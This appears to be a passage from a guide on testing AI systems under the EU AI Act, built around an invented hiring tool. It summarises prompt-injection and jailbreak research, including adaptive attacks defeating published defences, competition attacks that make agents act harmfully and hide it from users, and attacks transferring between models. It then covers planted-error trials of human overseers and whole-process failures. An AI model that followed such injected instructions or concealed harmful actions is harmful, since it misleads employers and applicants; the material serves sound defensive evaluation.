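Tests in which every attack fails need even more care. By the formula for failure-free runs, 299 failed attacks show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. The result doesn't cover attacks invented later, because testers can't randomly sample those in advance.

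In 2026 Anthropic described a security test that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in an account quoted on Willison's weblog. The testers used 72 scenarios to attack Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in "auto mode", which adds safeguards against dangerous actions. None of the 720 attempts against three recent models succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. But the testers ran each scenario ten times, and if the repeats added no information, the limit would be 4.1%.

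In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same product, running Claude Opus 5. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Willison (2026) describes Rehberger in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* as one of the most credible researchers in the field. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an effective attack existed outside the sample, so both results can be correct.

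Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. The seller should ask testers how many distinct methods they tried and how they decided that two methods were different.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its maker's rules). Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated method that they had not adapted to the defence.

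The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first calculated which changes to the text would help, the second trained a language model to write better attacks, the third repeatedly altered attempts and selected the promising ones, and the fourth came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the methods they considered most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

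Most defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences use extra instructions to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, went from a reported 2% to 96%.
- Four detectors try to recognise malicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

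On a selected set of cases, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while one automated method succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a single specialist would beat it. The seller still has good reason to use both human testers and automated methods.

The attackers had large computing budgets, and the automated attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores. An ordinary applicant would have neither, so the results don't predict how often applicants would succeed. They do show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is poor evidence of security, even for a defence that its creators tested carefully.

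Checks outside the model may withstand attacks for longer than the model's own defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from hundreds of rounds of replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked the replies before delivery, no planted secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

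This only partly helps the hiring tool. Code can look for a planted secret, and could also block a reply that contains another applicant's email address. It can't detect a manipulated "recommend", because it looks the same as a genuine one. For that, the seller needs other measures, such as removing text hidden from human readers before passing the file to the model.

### What newer models changed

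*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their operators' rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The researchers then ran a selection of these attacks and found that, for most models, ten attempts were enough to produce nearly every targeted violation.

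*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The competition's design was close to the hiring example. Each participant controlled part of one document, email or web page that an AI agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

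Despite the low figure for Opus 4.5, attacks on it succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Models' scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to their resistance to attack, and the relationship could have been due to chance, so a seller can't assume that a more capable model is more secure.

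Attacks that worked on a strong model were more likely to work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An applicant could therefore develop an attack on one model and use it against a hiring tool built on another. Nine participants submitted a group of 19 similar attacks that began with harmless content, such as a job application, and then added malicious commands. This group of attacks worked on nine models.

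Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most real attackers have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to trigger. They therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results. Most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from competition attacks. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

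However, the attacks in that benchmark are fixed, and the scores changed when its contents changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September system card reports 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Part of the difference may come from another change, which sent some requests to an older model.

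A stronger attacker made a far bigger difference. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a new version for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning switched on. The filter in the last column checks incoming data for hidden instructions.

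| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 against the earlier attacker and slightly less safe against the stronger one. The filter stopped most attacks on three of the models, but for every model, attackers still succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this threat model highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Results also depend heavily on the task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, the automated attacker for that setting succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts.

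Fable 5.1's result also shows why testers should attack the whole system. When a safety filter flags a request as risky, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It passed on about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A seller who tested only the newer model would have missed the weakness.

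### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Article 15 covers robustness in paragraph 4 and cybersecurity in paragraph 5, and the difference is whether someone caused the failure deliberately. This distinction is hard to apply to the hiring tool. An applicant who uses an AI writing assistant might accidentally leave the instruction "emphasise leadership experience" in the CV. If the shortlisting tool follows it, that is a robustness failure, but it would be a cybersecurity failure if another applicant had planted the same words on purpose. The tool's weakness is identical in both cases, and it may be impossible to tell from the file alone which one occurred.

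Nolte and colleagues point out that the distinction between accidental and deliberate threats also conflicts with older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both, yet Article 42(2) of the AI Act lets a certificate issued under that law count as evidence of cybersecurity in the AI Act's narrower sense.

The two paragraphs also set different standards. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower duty for cybersecurity, perhaps because providers have less control over outsiders than over their own faults. On that reading, the seller owes more protection against the forgotten instruction than against the planted one, even though applicants lose a place either way.

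It is also unclear who counts as an attacker. Paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties", but an applicant is authorised to send a CV. The better reading is that permission to apply doesn't include permission to give the tool instructions, because otherwise the most obvious attack on a hiring tool would fall outside the cybersecurity duty.

Nolte and colleagues propose calling a vulnerability AI-specific if it would disappear when fixed rules replaced the AI model. A hidden instruction to recommend the applicant is AI-specific, because a program that only counts keywords would ignore it, but hidden keywords copied from the job advertisement are not, because they would work on that program too. Draft prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific security, so a seller who followed it exactly might never test for hidden keywords.

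The seller can avoid most of these problems by testing for unwanted text wherever it comes from, recording the results under both paragraphs, and applying the stricter standard. Legal clarity would matter more after an incident, when an authority has to decide which duty the seller breached.

### What defences cost honest users

Every defence sometimes blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked so ordinary that detectors could not catch them without raising many more false alarms.

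Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when a detector is fairly good. Suppose 50 of the employer's 10,000 applications contain hidden instructions, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of honest applications. It would flag 45 attacks and 199 honest applications, so about four in five alarms would be false. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the recruiter would spend about 33 hours a year on them.

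If the tool rejected flagged applications automatically, the employer would save those hours, but about 20 qualified people would lose their chance of an interview. The errors might also affect some groups more than others. An applicant for an IT security job who lists prompt injection as a skill is more likely to trigger the detector than an applicant for an accounting job.

The acceptance criteria should therefore limit false alarms as well as successful attacks, and the seller should measure both on the same version of the tool. After each repair, the seller should repeat the accuracy test on honest applications, since a stricter filter may remove relevant text. The tool should send a flagged application to a recruiter without a recommendation and show the passage that caused the alarm, so that the recruiter can judge it quickly.

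## Testing human oversight: whether people catch and correct errors

Many safeguards for an AI system rely on a person to make the final judgment. For instance, when a security filter flags a CV, the tool passes it to a recruiter, which helps only if the recruiter judges it well. Testing human oversight therefore requires measuring what people do when the system is wrong.

In the invented hiring example, the tool rejects 8,650 applications a year, and 100 of those rejections are wrong. A recruiter who accepts every rejection leaves all 100 people without an interview, even though a human formally made each decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a recruiter's signature alone would not count as effective oversight.

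### Turning Article 14 into test items

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. A tester can turn each one into a behaviour to observe.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What a tester can observe in a recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Names the kinds of application the tool handles badly, and reports a staged jump in rejections |
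| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Finds qualified applicants whom the tool rejected about as often as a recruiter working without the tool |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Explains what the tool's stated confidence means and what its short reason leaves out |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Changes a wrong recommendation in the real software, without help |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Stops the tool during a staged fault, with every application still accounted for |

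Automation bias is the hardest of these to test because awareness of it is a state of mind. A recruiter can define automation bias correctly and still accept recommendations without reading them, so the test has to examine the recruiter's decisions.

Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers who have an override button also have the authority, skill and willingness to use it, and whether they can spare the time and effort. A recruiter who must justify every override to a manager will rarely make one. Overseers also need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly before they can intervene. These conditions help explain why a test failed. For example, if recruiters miss errors because the screen hides the second page of a CV, more training will not help.

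Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the checking to the other. The employer should therefore make one recruiter responsible for each application.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. This takes few resources and finds plain omissions, such as a missing button. But a recruiter overseeing an AI system could meet every item without ever opening a CV. Auditors could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as skills or the length of shifts, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the check.

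In an experiment, real overseers work with the system while researchers record whether they catch and correct bad outputs. This measures whether oversight works. However, it requires people who know how to run studies with human participants, and it takes overseers away from their jobs. The result may not apply to another employer, or to the same one after a software update or a change of staff. Some questions also have no agreed right answer. For example, fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

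Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. For a hiring tool, it would be better to use the checklist to decide whether the system is ready for an experiment. If the tool lacks an override button, for example, paying ten recruiters to test it would be a waste. The experiment should still go ahead if the checklist finds no problems.

### An experiment with planted errors

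The seller and the employer could run the experiment together:

1. Collect past or invented applications for which several experienced recruiters, judging separately, agreed on the right answer.
2. Use the recruiters who will work with the tool, and give them the real screen, their normal workload of about 40 applications a day and their usual interruptions.
3. Plant wrong rejections and wrong recommendations at random among ordinary cases. Tell the recruiters that they are in a trial, but not which cases are wrong or how many there are.
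4. Have a comparison group judge the same applications without seeing the tool's output.
5. Record every decision, the time it took and whether the recruiter opened the file.

Ten recruiters each handling 40 applications a day would get through 2,000 in five days. If 100 of those were planted wrong rejections and the recruiters reversed 40, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 50%. It would be wider if some recruiters were much better than others. If a quick trial planted only ten and the recruiters reversed four, the interval would run from 12% to 74%, making the result almost useless.

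Errors planted in 5% of applications are several times more common than the tool's real wrong rejections. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the trial will probably overstate how well the recruiters catch errors, but waiting for 100 natural errors would take a year.

The comparison group matters, even though it doubles the number of recruiters, because people may make the same errors without seeing the AI's suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients, some with suggestions from an AI assistant on the screen. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 56.9%. The assistant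 probably did not cause all 29 errors. The software also generated suggestions in the background for doctors who could not see them, and those doctors matched the wrong ones in 19 of 47 consultations, or 40.4%. Difficult cases evidently mislead both doctors and software. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance (P = 0.09). At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

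The same reasoning applies to recruiters. Suppose those using the tool pass over 60 of the 100 planted applicants. If the comparison group passes over 15, automation bias probably explains most of the misses. If the group passes over 55, these applications are hard to judge, and a warning about automation bias would achieve little.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can miss errors because they don't see them, or because they want overwhelming evidence before overruling the tool. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these causes. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily the reviewer intervenes in general.

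The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the tool is wrong. The amount varies from file to file along a bell curve, with a higher average for wrong outputs, and the reviewer intervenes whenever it passes a personal threshold. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses and F the share of right outputs. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.02) = −2.05. Then:

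Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. A positive c means a lean towards leaving the output alone.

If the recruiters reverse 40% of the 100 wrong rejections and 2% of the 8,550 correct ones, they advance 40 qualified people and 171 unqualified ones. With z(0.40) = −0.25 and z(0.02) = −2.05, their sensitivity is −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.8. Their response bias is ½ × (0.25 + 2.05) = 1.15, a strong tendency to accept rejections. The next table shows the effect of changing only sensitivity or only response bias.

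| Reviewers | Qualified people rescued | Unqualified people advanced |
|---|---|---|
| As tested (d′ = 1.8, c = 1.15) | 40 | 171 |
| Same sensitivity, no lean (d′ = 1.8, c = 0) | 82 | About 1,570 |
| Better sensitivity (d′ = 2.5), same 2% of right rejections reversed | 67 | 171 |

Telling recruiters to be more sceptical moves them towards the second row, where they rescue twice as many people but wrongly advance nine times as many. To reach the third row, they need something that helps them tell good applications from bad, such as the full CV beside the tool's reason.

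Reviewers may lean strongly toward accepting the tool's rejections even without automation bias. Right rejections outnumber wrong ones by 85.5 to 1, so a sensible reviewer should want strong evidence before reversing one. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold for these recruiters would be stricter still, and they would correctly advance about six people and wrongly advance about three. They actually reverse a rejection once the evidence is about eight times as likely to come from a wrong rejection as from a right one. That threshold suits an employer who considers losing a qualified applicant about 11 times as bad as advancing an unqualified one (85.5 / 8). The tester can attribute the lean to the tool only if the comparison group leans less.

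At two minutes a file, checking all 8,650 rejections takes about 288 hours a year, or just over seven hours for each mistaken rejection reversed. An employer may allow only 30 seconds a file instead, so the trial should give reviewers the amount of time the employer will pay for in practice.

Even with enough time, checking everything may be a poor method. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, or to focus on borderline cases. The study gathered opinions from four workshops and didn't measure which method caught more errors, but an employer could compare the methods in its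 own trial.

### How often experts follow wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine predates today's models. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

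| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions on the radiologists but did not eliminate it. The size of the effect is probably different in hospitals, because the suggestions in the study were wrong 12 times in 40, far more often than those of real systems, and no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare results after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone.

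A wrongly rejected applicant is more like a cancer that the AI fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it compared each reader's performance with and without AI.

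Experiments with language models suggest that how advice is presented affects whether people catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and collected 2,020 diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same answer 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the wrong top answer 63% to 80% of the time.

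GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and each figure rests on at most seven of the 20 cases, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were also 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, but that advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Still, the seller of a hiring tool should test the short reason shown beside each recommendation as well as the recommendation.

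Training may not be enough either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's advice on six cases. Those whose advice had serious errors planted in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect, but completing a course is weak evidence that someone will catch errors.

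Some of this behaviour has little to do with AI. The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

### Evidence that people resist wrong advice

Other studies found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

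Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77% of practice rounds correctly compared with 52% for the public, although the adjusted estimates account for this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

The researchers also classed about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. This probably overstates distrust. The number of trials is close to the total for all easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

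Identifying aircraft was not the participants' job, and the evidence on people doing their own work conflicts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies, some of which reported automation bias while others reported little or none. Results for domain experts differed even when the AI systems had similar levels of automation. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the confusion to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the intended users.

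The strongest evidence in favour of experts comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and were no more likely to raise a false alarm. The trial didn't measure how often they followed wrong advice from the AI, but any automation bias was too small to cancel the benefit.

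Sánchez offers an untested explanation for the difference between tasks. A radiologist can check a marked spot at a glance, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Checking a rejection that comes with a plausible reason is more like checking the diagnosis. The seller could make this easier by linking each reason to the lines of the CV that support it, though this would not help people notice a qualification that the tool overlooked.

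### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents review decisions as the recruiter does, but at a faster pace. A programming agent may ask permission for dozens or hundreds of actions a day, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. The company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

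Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. Still, the decline over a session should concern any employer whose recruiters work through a long queue.

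Smaller studies are consistent with this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

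For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

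A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Similarly, in the hiring example, a perfect reviewer would accept 98.8% of the tool's rejections, the recruiters accept 97.6%, and someone who never opens a file accepts 100%. An employer that looked only at acceptance rates could hardly tell them apart. Planted errors make them easy to distinguish, especially if the tester compares results on the first ten applications of the day with results on the last ten.

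### What provider and deployer owe

Article 14(4)(b) makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a warning paragraph in the manual is not enough, though some providers will probably conclude that it is. The paper's reason is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot know that the oversight is effective if it never checks whether the warning worked.

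Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer must still address the causes of this bias that it controls, such as workload. Their argument is plausible but untested, since the duties do not yet apply to hiring tools.

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build some oversight measures into the system and identify others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider might build a screen that shows the CV before the recommendation, and specify at least two minutes per file. If the employer then allows only 30 seconds, the provider's trial is no longer evidence about oversight in that workplace.

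Automation bias is hard to prove after something has gone wrong. One bad decision rarely shows it, because any recruiter can misjudge a CV. An expert could examine the logs for signs of inattention, such as a hundred rejections confirmed two seconds apart. Testing reviewers with planted errors before release gives much clearer evidence.

Measures against automation bias can also lead people to overrule the system too often. The Act mentions no other psychological bias, so a provider may find it safer to encourage too much overruling than too little. This would harm the employer and the applicants, for example when a recruiter who distrusts the tool rejects a qualified person it recommended. The acceptance criteria should therefore limit how often people overrule correct outputs, as well as how often they miss errors.

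Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require it for every high-risk system because of the cost. A test that takes a week of ten recruiters' time, plus a comparison group, seems reasonable for a tool that affects 10,000 applicants a year.

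### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

A more fundamental objection is that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight required. The rules then falsely reassure people that flawed systems are acceptable, and let vendors and agencies shift blame to the human overseers.

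Much of the evidence on automation bias supports the first part of this argument. As an example of the second part, the seller of a weak hiring model could defend it by pointing out that a recruiter makes every decision, then blame the recruiter for the 60 qualified people who were wrongly rejected. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

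However, the objection is strongest against oversight that nobody has tested. Green's own proposal would allow human oversight where an agency can support it with evidence, and a planted-error trial can provide some of that evidence. In the example, removing the recruiters would also leave 40 more qualified people without an interview. The evidence from breast screening suggests that well-designed cooperation between people and AI can do better than the existing process.

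A trial cannot establish whether an organisation should use the system at all, which Green thinks should be decided first. Green wants government agencies to justify that choice and submit it to public review before anyone relies on a person to oversee the system. The AI Act does not require public approval for a private employer's hiring tool.

The seller can avoid false reassurance by claiming only what the trial measured. For example, an employer can check the claim that "recruiters reversed 40% of wrong rejections and 2% of right ones, at two minutes a file", but "a human reviews every decision" gives no information about errors. If recruiters catch almost no wrong rejections, the seller should set the tool's pass mark for accuracy as if nobody were reviewing its rejections.

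## Testing the whole process: from real input to final consequence

A seller can separately test a hiring tool's recommendations, consistency and resistance to attack, and the recruiters who check it. But an applicant's result depends on all of these, and on the software that connects them. A whole-process test therefore starts when real input arrives and ends with the final consequence, which in hiring is an invitation or a rejection letter that reaches the right person.

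Suppliers often call this "end-to-end" testing, but the term has no agreed meaning. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) found that some writers use it for a single AI component that turns raw data into a final output, and others for a chain of components. The role of people is often unclear. A buyer who reads that a tool passed end-to-end testing should ask where the test began, where it ended, and whether any recruiters took part.

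### How parts that pass alone can fail together

Small failure rates add up across a process. Suppose that the upload page, the text extraction, the model, the recruiter's screen and the letter-writing software each handle 99% of applications without a technical fault, and that their faults are independent. All five then work for 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of applications, so about 490 of the employer's 10,000 applications are affected by at least one fault.

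Other failures arise in the connections, even though each part does what its specification requires:

- **Lost or altered input:** The upload page accepts photographs, but the extraction program reads only text files and returns a blank page. The model then rejects the blank page.
- **Wrong hand-off:** The model returns recommendations in the order it finishes them, but the screen lists them in order of arrival. One applicant gets another's recommendation.
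- **Missing logs:** The tool and the employer's database record the same application under different reference numbers, so nobody can match a recommendation to the decision that followed.
- **A fallback that never starts:** Recruiters are supposed to take over when the tool reports an error, but a frozen tool reports nothing.
- **Changed behaviour:** A recruiter who used to phone applicants about gaps in their CVs stops doing so, because the tool seems to have considered the gaps already.

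The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, in a process that failed at several points. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement over this use in December 2023. Employees uploaded photographs of people they suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When the software matched a customer to a photograph, employees received an alert on their phones. For most photographs, they were instructed to approach the customer, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

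According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used many poor-quality photographs, although a supplier had warned that such images were not useful and the company had set its own quality standards. Rite Aid did not ask its suppliers for accuracy tests, and its training barely covered false matches. A later version of the system let employees report a bad match, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did so. The FTC says that over five days the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single photograph, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

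The model was part of the problem, because a better one would have made fewer false matches. But anyone who compared alerts between stores would have seen that one person could not have visited them all. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use*, the company disputed the allegations and said it had ended what it called a pilot more than three years earlier. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the facts.

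### The hiring example from application to shortlist

In the invented example, the tool alone recommends 900 of the 1,000 qualified applicants and 450 unqualified ones. Recruiters then reverse 40% of the wrong rejections and 2% of the right ones. Suppose they also remove 70% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones.

| | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 900 | 450 |
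| Recruiters remove | −45 | −315 |
| Recruiters add from the rejections | +40 | +171 |
| Shortlist after review | 895 | 306 |
| Shortlist if file conversion first loses 3% of applications | 868 | 297 |

Precision rises from 66.7% to 74.5% (895 / 1,201), but sensitivity falls slightly, from 90% to 89.5%, because the recruiters reinstate 40 qualified applicants but reject 45 others who were also qualified. Human review therefore mainly saves interviewers' time, even if the employer introduced it to protect applicants.

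File conversion happens before the tool sees anything, so no test of the model or the recruiters would reveal the 3% loss. It removes 300 applications, 30 of them from qualified people, of whom about 27 would have made the shortlist. Let L be the share of applications lost, S the tool's sensitivity, w the share of right recommendations that recruiters remove, and h the share of wrong rejections that they reverse. Then:

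Process sensitivity = (1 − L) × [S × (1 − w) + (1 − S) × h]

With the figures above, this is 0.97 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.868.

The formula helps a team decide what to repair first. Fixing the file conversion would raise the number of qualified people on the shortlist from 868 to 895. The team could also reach 895 by leaving the conversion broken and halving the tool's wrong rejections, from 100 to 50 in every 1,000 qualified applicants. Repairing a file converter is probably much cheaper than improving a model that much, but a team that tests only the model will not know that repairing the converter is an option.

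Statistical accuracy falls only from 95.9% to 95.7%, because 270 of the 300 lost applications came from unqualified people and were counted as correct rejections.

### Losses in one group, and errors with a common cause

The example so far assumes that the conversion software loses applications at random. Suppose instead that all 300 lost applications come from applicants who trained abroad, because these applications include scanned certificates. This group makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and 100 of them are qualified. As in the accuracy example, the tool recommends 60 of these 100 and 840 of the 900 other qualified applicants. Recruiters correct the tool's errors at the same rates in both groups.

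| Qualified people on the shortlist | No loss | 3% lost at random | All losses among those trained abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained abroad (100) | 73 | 71 | 51 |
| Others (900) | 822 | 797 | 822 |
| Total | 895 | 868 | 873 |

When the losses are concentrated among applicants who trained abroad, a qualified applicant in that group has a 51% chance of being shortlisted, down from 73%, while other qualified applicants still have a 91% chance. A tester who looked only at the total might prefer this fault to the random one, because the total is slightly better when the people who lose out were less likely to be shortlisted anyway. A random loss is also unlikely to affect the same person at the next employer, whereas a converter that can't read foreign certificates will fail the same people at every employer that uses it.

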